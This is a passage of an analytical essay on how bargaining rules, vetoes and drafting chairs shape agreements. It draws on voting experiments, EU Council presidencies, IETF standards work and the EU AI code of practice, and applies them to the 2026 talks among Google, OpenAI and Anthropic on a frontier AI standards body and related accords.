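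Proposers without chat gained almost nothing from their tougher demands. After losses from delay, the member whose proposal finally passed received 52 tokens on average, compared with 50 from an immediate equal split. The highest-earning responder received only 40. Under unanimity, then, a coordinator in the proposer's position would have given up very little by agreeing to equal terms at the start, and the others would have gained a lot.

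A coordinator that makes proposals under majority rule has a reason to meet each developer privately and learn the least it would accept. Developers could protect themselves by negotiating jointly. The experiments only partly support this, because the students could usually choose between private and public messages. They chose private messages when they could be left out of a deal and public ones when they could not, so the voting rule may account for much of the difference.

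### A single party with a veto

A developer may have a veto that the others lack, for instance because a standard would be worthless without it. Suppose three parties divide 1 and two votes are enough, but one of them must be party V's. A lottery picks the proposer in each round. Write v for what V expects before the draw, and w for what each of the other two expects. Then

v = ⅓(1 − δw) + ⅔δv, and

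w = ⅓(1 − δv) + ⅓ · ½ · δw.

When V proposes, it offers δw to one of the other two players, chosen with equal probability, in return for a vote. When another player proposes, that player has to offer V δv. With δ = 0.95, V's expected share v is 0.84, and each other player's expected share w is only 0.08. V keeps 0.92 when it proposes and gets 0.80 when it does not. As δ approaches 1, V's share approaches the whole gain. Faster meetings reduce the proposer's advantage under unanimity, but they make a sole veto more valuable.

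Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) tested this game in *Veto power in committees*. According to Baranski and Morton's summary, when a deal paid only two members, V got 62% of the money as proposer and 52% as responder, so V received more than the other member even when that member made the offer. In a similar experiment by Michalis Drouvelis, Maria Montero and Martin Sefton, V got 67% as proposer and 61% as responder, although theory predicted 98% in both roles.

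These vetoes often delayed agreement. Nearly half of the agreements in both experiments came only after at least one proposal failed, whereas in the pooled games without a veto, 85% of first proposals passed. Kagel and colleagues also found that members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than those with one.

The dissertation behind the study, *Essays on veto bargaining games* (2007), concludes that a veto combined with the right to propose gives a member excessive power, and suggests limiting veto holders' ability to chair committees. This is an argument against letting an AI company chair the talks if no standard could work without that company. A chair that only convenes the talks would be less of a problem, because the veto holder in the experiment could also make offers.

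Adding a member can also remove a veto. Drouvelis and colleagues added a fourth, weaker member to such a group so that the others could pass a proposal without V. As theory predicted, V earned less and the other original members earned more than before, even though they now shared the money with a newcomer. A small developer might therefore welcome another entrant to the talks if the others could then reach an agreement without a dominant company.

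Extra votes can affect bargaining even when they give a party no real power. In some of the experiments that Baranski and Morton pooled, members had different numbers of votes, but any two of the three could still pass a proposal. Members with more votes demanded more as proposers and were more likely to refuse a given offer. Giving larger companies more votes in a standards body might therefore make them harder to satisfy, even if the extra votes never decided an outcome.

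### Why proposers ask for less

A dislike of inequality does not easily explain the results under majority rule. Maria Montero showed in 2007 that adding a standard form of this dislike to Baron and Ferejohn's model can increase the proposer's predicted share, because a responder who hates being left out will accept less now to avoid that risk in the next round. The experiments with chat also count against a fixed preference for equality, because similar students demanded equal splits under unanimity but asked for others to get nothing under majority rule.

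Fear of rejection explains more of why proposers keep less than predicted. In Miller and Vanberg's groups of three under majority rule, responders rejected 46% of the positive offers that were below an equal share. The predicted offer, 17% of the total, is about half of an equal share, so a proposer who made it would have run a large risk of rejection. Proposers also could not tell who would accept less. When chat let them find out, the proposer's share rose, closing 57% of the gap to the predicted share in Agranov and Tergiman's majority-rule experiment and 84% in Baranski and Kagel's.

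Retaliation against a failed proposer only slightly raises the share needed to win a vote. Baranski and Morton estimate that when a proposal fails in a group of three, each of the other two members can expect 36% of the money in the next round, instead of 33%. If delay costs nothing, each should accept anything above 36%, so a proposer could win one of their votes and still keep about 64%. Proposers asked for only about half.

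Responders may also overestimate their chance of proposing next. Salvatore Nunnari and Jan Zapal suggest that people who have just lost the lottery feel that their turn is due, and so demand more for their votes. This could explain part of the gap. But Baranski and Morton calculate that an equal split between a proposer and one partner would be justified only if the proposer thought its own chance of being drawn again was close to zero.

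Inexperience is a weaker explanation. Proposers ask for more as they play more games, but the increase slows. Agranov and Tergiman had one group of students play 30 majority games without chat. In the last 15 games, proposers got an average of 105 tokens, no more than proposers who played only 15 games in total.

People still seem to overvalue the right to propose. In *Multilateral Bargaining with Proposer Selection Contest*, Kim and Kim (2020) let students spend money to improve their chance of becoming the proposer. The winners took less than Yildirim's model predicts, which made the right less valuable, but students spent more on it than it was worth. Developers that lobby hard for the drafting role could make the same mistake.

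### From students to companies

The students earned little, knew exactly how much money there was and played against strangers whom the computer reshuffled after every game. Miller and Vanberg caution that their tightly structured procedure leaves out much of what happens in real negotiations, such as meetings with lobbyists and other interested parties. Developers' talks will also involve more than exchanging offers and votes. The direction of an effect is therefore more likely than its size to carry over to those talks, especially where several experiments have found the same direction, as they have for communication under majority rule.

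Companies might exploit the right to propose more fully than students did. They negotiate in teams, and in one experiment in Baranski and Morton's survey, teams acting as single decision-makers left other parties out more often and kept larger shares as proposers than individuals did. Companies will also have many private conversations before a vote. But the retaliation in these experiments occurred within a single game, and companies that negotiate repeatedly have more to fear from it.

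The source of the money also affects how groups divide it. In most of these experiments, the experimenter supplied the money. In a 2016 experiment by Andrzej Baranski, groups of five first produced it by investing in a common fund, then tended to share it in proportion to what each member had invested. The benefits of a safety standard likewise come from the developers' own restraint, so a developer that slows down the most might expect better terms, whoever writes the proposal.

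A voluntary standard among a few companies that talk constantly looks most like the experiment with unanimity and chat, in which the proposer had no advantage. But the students in that experiment had an obvious fair split of 50 tokens each. A 30-day review affects a company that releases a model every month very differently from one that releases a model every year, so developers could disagree about what equal treatment means. The proposer might then gain by choosing the definition that suits it best, which no proposer in these experiments could do.

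## Chairs who draft the text

A chair who writes the first draft chooses its definitions, including what counts as equal treatment, even without a vote. Unlike the voters in the agenda-setter model, the parties can amend, replace or ignore the draft. Even so, European Union governments tend to get better results when they hold the chair, although researchers disagree about how much of the improvement comes from holding it.

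### Where a chair's influence comes from

Tallberg (2006) explains in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* why governments give chairs power. Large negotiations can stall because the agenda is overcrowded or keeps changing. They can also fail because the parties hide what they would accept, so nobody notices that a deal is possible. A chair can help with both problems, but the powers it uses to do so also let it favour its own views.

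One of these tools is control of the agenda. The chair decides the order of the issues, how often the parties meet and who speaks, and then sums up what they have agreed. It also decides whether they work from competing proposals or from a single negotiating text. With a single text, a party that dislikes a clause has to persuade the others to change it, while those that like it can stay silent.

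The chair also has private information. Governments tell it in confidence what they could accept, in meetings that EU negotiators call "confessionals". Suppose developer A would accept a safety review of up to 18 days and B up to 22, while C wants at least 10 days and D at least 12. Any review of 12 to 18 days would suit all four. In public, however, A insists on no more than 10 days and D on at least 20, so agreement looks impossible.

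A chair who knows the true limits can rescue the talks by proposing a review length within the range, and can choose where in the range it falls. A chair who favours strict rules will propose 18 days, and A has no way of knowing that D would have settled for 12. If three of the four votes were enough, the chair could get anything from 10 to 22 days. This fits Tallberg's prediction that majority rule gives chairs more influence over who gains than unanimity does.

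How the parties choose the chair matters too. If the role rotates, each party can tolerate some favouritism because its own turn will come. If the parties elect a chair from among themselves, Tallberg expects them to choose someone with moderate or weak views on the issue, and perhaps to set time limits or appoint co-chairs who monitor each other. A chair who is an official of an international organization usually favours that organization's goals, and so sides with the most ambitious parties on each issue. An independent safety expert chairing talks between AI developers might also side with the most ambitious developers.

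Tallberg also sets out a rival theory, in which chairs try to be neutral because they think it is right, and influence the parties by persuading them. The two theories can be hard to tell apart, because a selfish chair also has reason to appear neutral. A chair will lose its main advantage if the parties distrust it, because they will stop telling it their limits.

Good chairing may matter more for reaching an agreement than for deciding who gains from it. The UN climate summit in Copenhagen broke down in 2009, but governments reached agreement in Cancún a year later. *The 'power of process'* argues that the governments' power and interests had barely changed in between, and attributes much of the difference to how the hosts and the UN managed the talks. This comparison covers only two summits, and negotiators at the second could learn from the first.

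### Europe's rotating chair

The best measurements of a drafting chair's power come from the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws. The presidency, which passes to a different government every six months, chairs most of the meetings, keeps the negotiating text and suggests compromises. According to *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, a review of the research, a simple majority of governments can overrule the presidency's procedural decisions, and the other governments can propose any amendments they like. The presidency can therefore shape the text as its drafter but can't impose an offer.

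Presidencies influence the schedule. Häge (2017) studied how the Council divided its working-party meetings among policy areas from 1995 to 2014. In most areas, changes of presidency accounted for 10% to 35% of the variation over time. This is probably an upper limit on the effect of the presidency's own priorities, because other short-lived events could have coincided with its six months in office.

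Other governments mostly accept this use of the chair. The Council's handbook allows a presidency to set political priorities but tells it to remain neutral on the content of a law. The schedule can still affect content. In 1999 the German presidency postponed the formal adoption of a directive on scrap cars that governments had already informally agreed on, and used the time to gather enough allies to block it.

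Evidence on the content of laws is harder to interpret. A government that likes the final text may have influenced it, or may have wanted what most others wanted. In *The Council Presidency*, Warntjen (2008) tries to separate these explanations using 94 disputed issues from proposals pending in 1999 or 2000. Experts had placed each government's position and the final outcome on a scale from 0 to 100.

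Warntjen predicts what the governments would have agreed if the presidency gave no advantage. For one prediction, Warntjen assumes compromise and averages the governments' positions, giving more weight to those with more voting power and those that cared more about the issue. For the other, Warntjen assumes hard bargaining, in which the most reluctant government whose vote is needed gets its ideal outcome. A government then counts as successful if the actual outcome was closer to its position than the prediction was. The table gives the estimated chance of success with and without support from the European Commission, the EU executive that proposes the laws.

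| Prediction used for comparison | Commission support | Not in the chair | In the chair at adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | No | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Hard bargaining | Yes | 32.4% | 55.7% |
| Compromise | No | 28.2% | 43.7% |
| Compromise | Yes | 49.9% | 66.3% |

Holding the chair when the Council adopts a law raises a government's chance of success by about 16 to 23 percentage points, roughly as much as having the Commission's support. But this estimate rests on a small part of the data, because only one government holds the chair at each adoption. At most 94 of the study's 1,381 observations come from governments in that position.

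The results also don't show how far the presidency moved the text. Warntjen avoids comparing distances because 100 points can mean very different things. In an education programme, 100 points separated no funding from €2.5 billion on one issue, and the phrase "European Dimension of Education" from "European Education Area" on another.

A government gained no reliable advantage from holding the chair when the Commission introduced a proposal, or when the Council reached its first political agreement. This counts against the idea that a chair gains mainly by framing the issues early. Warntjen suggests that private information and time pressure help the chair near the end, or that the chair influences when the Council decides rather than what.

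Thomson, in *The council presidency in the European Union*, also finds that outcomes favour the government in the chair at adoption. *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making* (2007) finds that the presidency has extra bargaining power only in the final stages. Both studies use the same data as Warntjen, so they are not independent confirmation.

They also share a serious problem, because the presidency can affect which laws the Council adopts during its term. Suppose a chair has no influence over any text, and half of the pending proposals happen to suit it. If it finishes those and leaves the rest to its successor, every law adopted in its term will suit it. The British government, for example, had serious objections to a directive on working time, and stalled the negotiations when it held the presidency in 1992.

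LSE (2021) describes a study arguing that the Commission can use the rotating presidency strategically as a source of power. If the Commission waited for a friendly presidency before pushing a proposal, a good result for the chair could reflect the Commission's influence. Warntjen controls for the Commission's support, but not for its timing.

Budget talks offer better evidence because the EU sets a budget every year and governments know the order of presidencies in advance. This makes it harder for a presidency to avoid a decision it dislikes. *Who gets what, when, and how revisited* (Aksoy, 2010) examines EU budgets from 1977 to 2003 and finds that governments gained financially from holding the presidency when the money was allocated. *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion* (Carnegie and Marinov, 2017) finds that countries received considerably more EU aid if their former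 colonizer held the presidency when the budget was made.

It is puzzling that the other governments allowed this, since they could see where the money was going and could have overruled the chair. They may have thought the sums too small to fight over, or expected to do the same when they held the chair. If the second explanation is right, a permanent chair of an AI standards body would meet more resistance than a rotating one.

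Case studies mostly find that presidencies have little influence over content. In 1994 the German presidency made a last-minute change that brought a pollution directive closer to German rules. It met fierce resistance, although parts of the change survived. In 2007 Germany gave up its own fairly accommodating position on Russia to build a common one. France was more successful in 2000, when it presented its own positions as compromises in the talks on the Treaty of Nice and used its control of the text to limit alternatives. But France is one of the largest member states, so it is hard to tell how much of its influence came from the chair.

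Since 2007, EU governments have also coordinated their Council presidencies in groups of three. *Voting Behavior in the Council of the European Union*, by van Gruisen, Vangerven and Crombez, covers votes on 1,038 laws between 2007 and 2014. Governments were more likely to vote in favour while they belonged to the current trio, but holding the presidency itself made no significant further difference. A vote in favour is a crude measure of success, because a government may support a law it would have preferred to change.

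Together, the studies suggest that a chair who is also a party to the talks has a modest advantage, especially near the end. They provide less evidence about an independent chair, who has no national budget share to increase and may care more about reaching an agreement.

### Standards committees and the cost of waiting

Technical standards are closer to AI safety standards in that companies bargain over rules for their own products. These companies usually decide by consensus. Mark Nottingham explains that they do this partly to avoid the gaming that comes with voting, and partly because several legal frameworks encourage or require consensus. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, also relies on consensus because it has no formal membership and so cannot determine who would be entitled to vote.

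Consensus at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) became slower as the internet became more valuable. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measures delay by how long proposals took to get from a first draft to consensus. Longer delays could have had purely technical causes, such as more complex proposals, so he compares proposed standards with documents that went through a similar process but did not set a standard, which gave companies less reason to fight over them. He also looks at how many participants came from private companies.

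He links the slowdown between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would gain that the internet's rapid commercialization had created. A company that had already built a product around one design could lose a lot if the committee chose another. AI developers that have already built their own testing systems are in a similar position. The study explains delay but does not show whether the people who drafted the standards got better terms.

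*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) models consensus as a *war of attrition*, in which each side waits for the other to give in. The sides cannot pay each other or compromise on substance. Waiting is wasteful but may help the better proposal win.

Suppose two developers each have a draft standard. Each draft's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each developer knows only the quality of its own. Both benefit in proportion to the quality of the winning draft, but its author benefits twice as much as the other developer. The developer with the better draft has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer and always wins. But a developer with a draft of quality x gives in only once delay has destroyed a fraction x² of the standard's value, which is 25% for a draft of quality 0.5.

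Tossing a coin at the start would avoid the delay but pick the worse draft half the time. Alternatively, a neutral party that knows nothing about the drafts could let the developers wait for a while, then toss a coin if neither has given in. The table shows the average quality of the winning draft, minus the loss from delay. If the developers could identify the better draft immediately, this average would be 0.67.

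| Author's benefit compared with the other developer's | Immediate coin toss | Waiting contest | Neutral party ends the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 3 times | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 5 times | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The neutral party does best in all three cases because developers with poor drafts give in before the coin toss, while those with good drafts don't keep waiting long. It should step in sooner when the authors have more at stake. In the example, it steps in once delay has destroyed 11% of the value in the first case, 8% in the second and 5% in the third. A waiting contest is worse than an immediate coin toss when the author's benefit is more than about 2.4 times the other developer's.

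A neutral chair could be useful without any technical judgement of its own, provided that the developers accept its decisions. Making such decisions gives a chair more power than drafting the text does. IETF chairs have some of this power, because they judge when a working group has reached "rough consensus", which does not require everyone to agree. In talks on a voluntary AI standard, a developer that the chair decided against could still refuse to sign.

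### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest completed case of independent chairs drafting a standard for AI developers. The code describes one way for companies that provide general-purpose models to meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Signing it is voluntary.

The Commission's AI Office convened the talks, which opened in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who chaired the group on companies' internal governance. The chairs received written comments on each draft and held separate workshops with the companies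 that provide the models. These workshops, like the Council's confessionals, gave the chairs a chance to learn what the companies would accept.

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

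The list of dangers that companies must always assess became shorter. The first draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; manipulation; large-scale discrimination; and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final version requires every signatory to the safety chapter to assess the first four. Companies must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over whether to treat discrimination as one.

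The number of safety commitments also fell, from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final version. This is only weak evidence that the rules became more lenient, because the chairs merged some of the commitments. The exceptions to the outside testing requirement are more informative. Under the final version, a company must have independent outside evaluators test a model unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

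The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the copyright rules as overreach. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

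A company that refuses to sign the code must still show that it meets its legal duties in some other way. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On that timetable, a signatory that ignores the code in late 2026 risks its reputation and, if it does not comply in another way, a fine.

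### Whose preferences did the code follow?

The code went beyond what the least willing large developer would accept, as Meta's decision not to sign shows. Unlike the Council, the chairs did not need anyone's consent to finish the text, so they could go ahead without one company as long as enough others signed. They could also rely on the law to bind companies that did not sign, which a voluntary standards body in the United States could not do at first.

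The Act also limited how lenient the chairs could be. The Commission and the member states had to judge whether the code was adequate, and the Commission could have imposed common rules if the code was not ready or was inadequate. The chairs therefore had to write a code that was strict enough for the regulators and acceptable to most of the leading companies. Their own views could affect the text only within that range, and nobody outside the talks knows how wide it was.

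The signatures on a code do not show whether the chairs moved it towards their own view. Suppose that, on a scale of strictness from 0 to 100, the chairs want 80, and the most reluctant company whose signature they need wants 25 but would accept 50. A code at 50 is the strictest that company would sign, so the chairs would have used all their influence to get it. To see that they had moved the code, however, one would have to know that the company wanted 25. A code at 25 would suggest that the chairs had little influence or made little use of it.

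xAI's partial signature gives a hint about how the structure of the text mattered. The company accepted the safety chapter while objecting to the copyright rules, so it might have rejected a single package. Dividing the code into chapters gained a signature for the safety rules, but it also made the other rules easier to refuse. This is a choice that a drafter can make without changing any of the obligations.

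The companies' comments on each draft would be better evidence, if researchers could match them to the changes that followed. If the chairs weakened a rule only after a company threatened not to sign, and kept similar rules that companies merely disliked, that would suggest that the companies' limits determined the text. If the chairs kept a rule despite such a threat and the company signed anyway, they could demand more than the company had claimed. Showing that a change came after a threat would not be enough, because the chairs might have dropped the rule for legal reasons or because a civil-society group persuaded them.

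Researchers would also need to know what each company was already doing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before the first draft. A clause that repeats those frameworks requires little change, so researchers can't infer anything about the chairs' influence from the companies' acceptance of it. They can learn more from clauses that required companies to change their practices.

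Many of the same companies dealt with different chairs across the four working groups, so the groups could also be compared by adapting Warntjen's method. Experts would record the companies' and chairs' positions on each disputed clause, predict a compromise from the companies' positions alone, and check whether the final text was closer to the chairs' views than the predicted compromise was. Ideally, they would use views the chairs had published before their appointment, because a first draft may already include concessions the chairs expected to have to make.

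## The 2026 talks among leading AI developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing a common standard in 2026 without a federal law comparable to the law that supported the EU's code of practice. They have not published their drafts or any record of who conceded what. Outsiders therefore know the order of events and some of the final texts, but have to infer how much influence each party had.

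### From a proposal to a planned authority

In mid-July, Hassabis published his proposal for a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit funded by member fees. It writes rules, enforces them and licenses securities professionals, all under the authority of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency.

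A working group from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began meeting the same month, according to a Hong Kong news item, etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Altman said the leading developers would have to create a standards body even without the government's support.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out three steps. The first is to embed outside evaluators, a step Anthropic took on its own. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. The third is for democratic governments to seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call to slow down. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing standards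 when the essay appeared.

The Information reported on 24 September that the companies tentatively planned to call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to a Chinese summary of that report (李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself.

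The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). 李 adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government got further involved.

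The authority does not appear to exist yet. In the clearest company statement, OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on an idea that grew out of Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). None of the three seems to have announced a launch by early December. When Amodei reviewed progress in late November, he pointed to Anthropic's embedded evaluators and the White House accord, and proposed legislation as the next step.

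### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all three.

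The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it has no legal force itself. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su and two Palantir executives as attendees who did not sign. It is unclear whether the White House asked them to sign, so their missing signatures are weak evidence of disagreement.

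The signatories and the White House interpreted the accord differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If politicians adopt Sacks's view, the accord could make a binding law less likely.

### Two later declarations

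In November, six governments and ten AI companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers, shut down systems that go wrong, and develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere signed. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed but still could.

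Cohere signed the declaration even though its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had accused the leading American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez's complaint was about who writes the rules. Government backing for the declaration may have addressed that complaint, or Cohere may have found the commitments easy to accept.

The second declaration, the Dumfries House Principles, appeared on 4 December. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that hosts policy conferences, then ran confidential discussions and drafted the text. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories.

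One coordinator often holds powers that were divided in these talks. King Charles only convened the companies, the foundation drafted the principles but had no vote, and the companies made the decisions. The foundation's director credited the king's "unique convening power" for the gathering, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). The ten principles do not prescribe a regulatory system. One principle, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Anthropic, which wants slower development, and Nvidia, whose chief executive opposes new AI regulation, could both sign that principle without changing much.

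### Who could refuse, and at what cost

The table sets out the publicly known facts about each negotiation.

| | Who wrote the text | Companies | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority (planned) | Working group of the three founders | 3 | None announced |
| White House accord | Not public | 6 signed, others attended | No legal penalty |
| Paris call | Not public | 10 signed | No enforcement method announced |
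| Dumfries House Principles | Ditchley Foundation | At least 5 signed | No legal penalty |

Any company could refuse to sign, but whether it could also stop the others is mostly a matter of inference. Each of the three founders probably has a near-veto over the Standards Authority, because an industry body would carry much less weight if one of them left. Neither Google nor Meta had a veto over the Paris call, which went ahead without them. Trump could presumably have announced an accord with five signatures, though the absence of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic would have been embarrassing.

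In every case, the companies' immediate fallback was to keep their own safety policies and obey existing laws. Stricter rules were possible but a long way off. California's governor ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws on 18 September, with recommendations due within two months. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's G20 presidency to build a coalition of governments willing to regulate AI.

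Refusing may still have been politically risky. A company that turned down the president in front of its rivals might reasonably have worried about government contracts or export licences. Nobody has reported a threat to either, and the executives who attended without signing do not appear to have suffered for it.

### Which models fit

The founding of the Standards Authority looks most like three-party bargaining under unanimity. In that model, the proposer's advantage almost disappears when the parties can reply quickly. If counteroffers are monthly and delay shrinks the gain by 10% a year, a proposer picked at random gets 33.9% of it, against an equal share of 33.3%. Proposers also had no advantage in the experiments that required unanimity and allowed chat. Making the first proposal, as Hassabis did, should therefore have gained Google little in the division of burdens.

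The public record is consistent with this but can't confirm it. The plan kept Hassabis's FINRA model and his emphasis on testing before release. It dropped the federal oversight he had wanted, apparently because of the White House rather than objections from OpenAI or Anthropic. Amodei and Altman had also called for a government role, so the plan is probably not the first choice of any of the three leaders. The collapse of the federal version seems to have affected the plan more than who spoke first.

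Zuckerberg and Huang influenced the outcome from outside the working group. Their opposition to the executive order helped change what the three companies could expect if their talks failed. In the earlier model of strictness, cutting the chance of a strict law from 40% to 20% lowers the strictest standard that three developers will all accept from 0.7 to 0.6. These probabilities are invented, since nobody published odds on the order. A developer that wants weaker rules may therefore do better by lobbying against the law than by joining the talks.

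The White House accord resembles the agenda-setter model under unanimity, in which the most reluctant party limits how strict the agreement can be. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards days earlier, preferring to leave each company responsible for its own products. The accord calls for roughly this arrangement, plus an outside auditor. In the model, if the parties' preferences are evenly spaced, increasing the number of parties from three to six lowers the limit on strictness from 0.5 to 0.29.

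A simpler explanation is that Trump proposed a weak text because he preferred one. He had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" and wanted the industry to regulate itself. The accord would then reflect the convener's wishes and not Meta's limit. The final text fits both explanations, but an early draft could help tell them apart. If the draft was much stricter and became weaker after Meta or Nvidia objected, the reluctant companies probably set the terms.

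For the Paris call, the free-rider model fits better. Google and Meta can benefit if the ten signatories test their own models more carefully, and they lose nothing by staying out. Under this model, such an agreement will either require little of its members or attract few of the companies it would burden. The call has attracted ten signatories, but it's too early to know how much they will do.

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercially available models. This is the only negotiation reported to aim at a binding contract. Each company would give the other access and promise not to retain the other's data. These symmetrical terms fit Rubinstein's model, which predicts nearly equal shares for two patient parties, but they barely test it because an equal exchange is also the obvious arrangement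 between two similar companies.

### Starting with three and admitting others later

The Standards Authority would begin with the companies that most support it. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, although their models could come under the standards later if they exceed capability thresholds. The authority would set those thresholds. The working group had not decided who could become a member.

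A small founding group can agree on stricter rules. Suppose three founders would accept a standard of 0.5, and a fourth developer's ideal is 0.1. If the fourth joins the talks with a veto, the standard falls to 0.2 for everyone. If the founders go ahead without it, they follow a standard of 0.5 and the fourth follows none. Average strictness is then 0.375 instead of 0.2, which is an improvement unless the least careful developer determines the risk.

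Critics expect the founders to benefit from this order of events. Later entrants would face a finished text that they could only accept or refuse, like the responder in an ultimatum game. Founders could also resist later amendments, since a unanimity rule protects the existing terms. AI Central's opinion piece *Incumbent Advantage* makes this case about the White House accord. It argues that the signatories already operate all four layers of control, so if Congress turned the accord into law, they would comply from the first day while smaller companies paid to build the same systems.

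In the earlier example of voluntary signing, each developer's cost was 5. Suppose a law later makes the standard compulsory, and complying still costs a newcomer 5 but costs a founder only 1, because the founders wrote the rules around their existing practice. All of them get the same safety benefit, so each founder ends up 4 ahead of each newcomer.

If signing stays voluntary and costs everyone the same, founding the standard looks like a bad bargain. The founders pay for the tests and staff the new body while their rivals wait. In the same example, each founder gets a payoff of 1 and each outsider gets 6.

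Which account is right depends mostly on whether customers, insurers or the law penalize developers for staying out. Developers currently seem to lose very little by refusing. The White House accord is unenforceable, and Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers have not been set out. So the founders look more like volunteers carrying a burden than gatekeepers. That would change quickly if a government adopted their standard.

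The founders may be counting on such a change. The law that Amodei proposed in November would require embedded evaluators, which Anthropic already has, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and pacing of frontier development. A company that adopts costly practices early has both an honest safety reason and a commercial reason to want its rivals bound by them, and others can't tell from the request which one motivates it.

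The membership terms should be better evidence of the founders' motives. In the voluntary example, each extra signature is worth 2 to every founder, so founders who mainly want less risk should make joining easy. They might lower fees for small companies, accept different testing methods and give new members a vote on revisions. Founders who mainly want protection from competitors would benefit more from high fixed costs and rules closely modeled on their own procedures. Strict rules alone would be weak evidence of motive, because dangerous models may need strict rules regardless of who builds them.

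Some people familiar with industry bodies doubt that the authority will have much effect in either direction. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety standards. According to 李, one person who had worked with the forum thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organizations mainly to be seen responding to public concern.

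### An outside leader and outside experts

The three companies have been looking for an outsider to run the authority. ETV Bharat reports that they approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. They also discussed former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and investor David Friedberg. For scientific adviser, they considered Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. 李 cautions that nobody had formally contacted some of the candidates, and that some may no longer have been under consideration.

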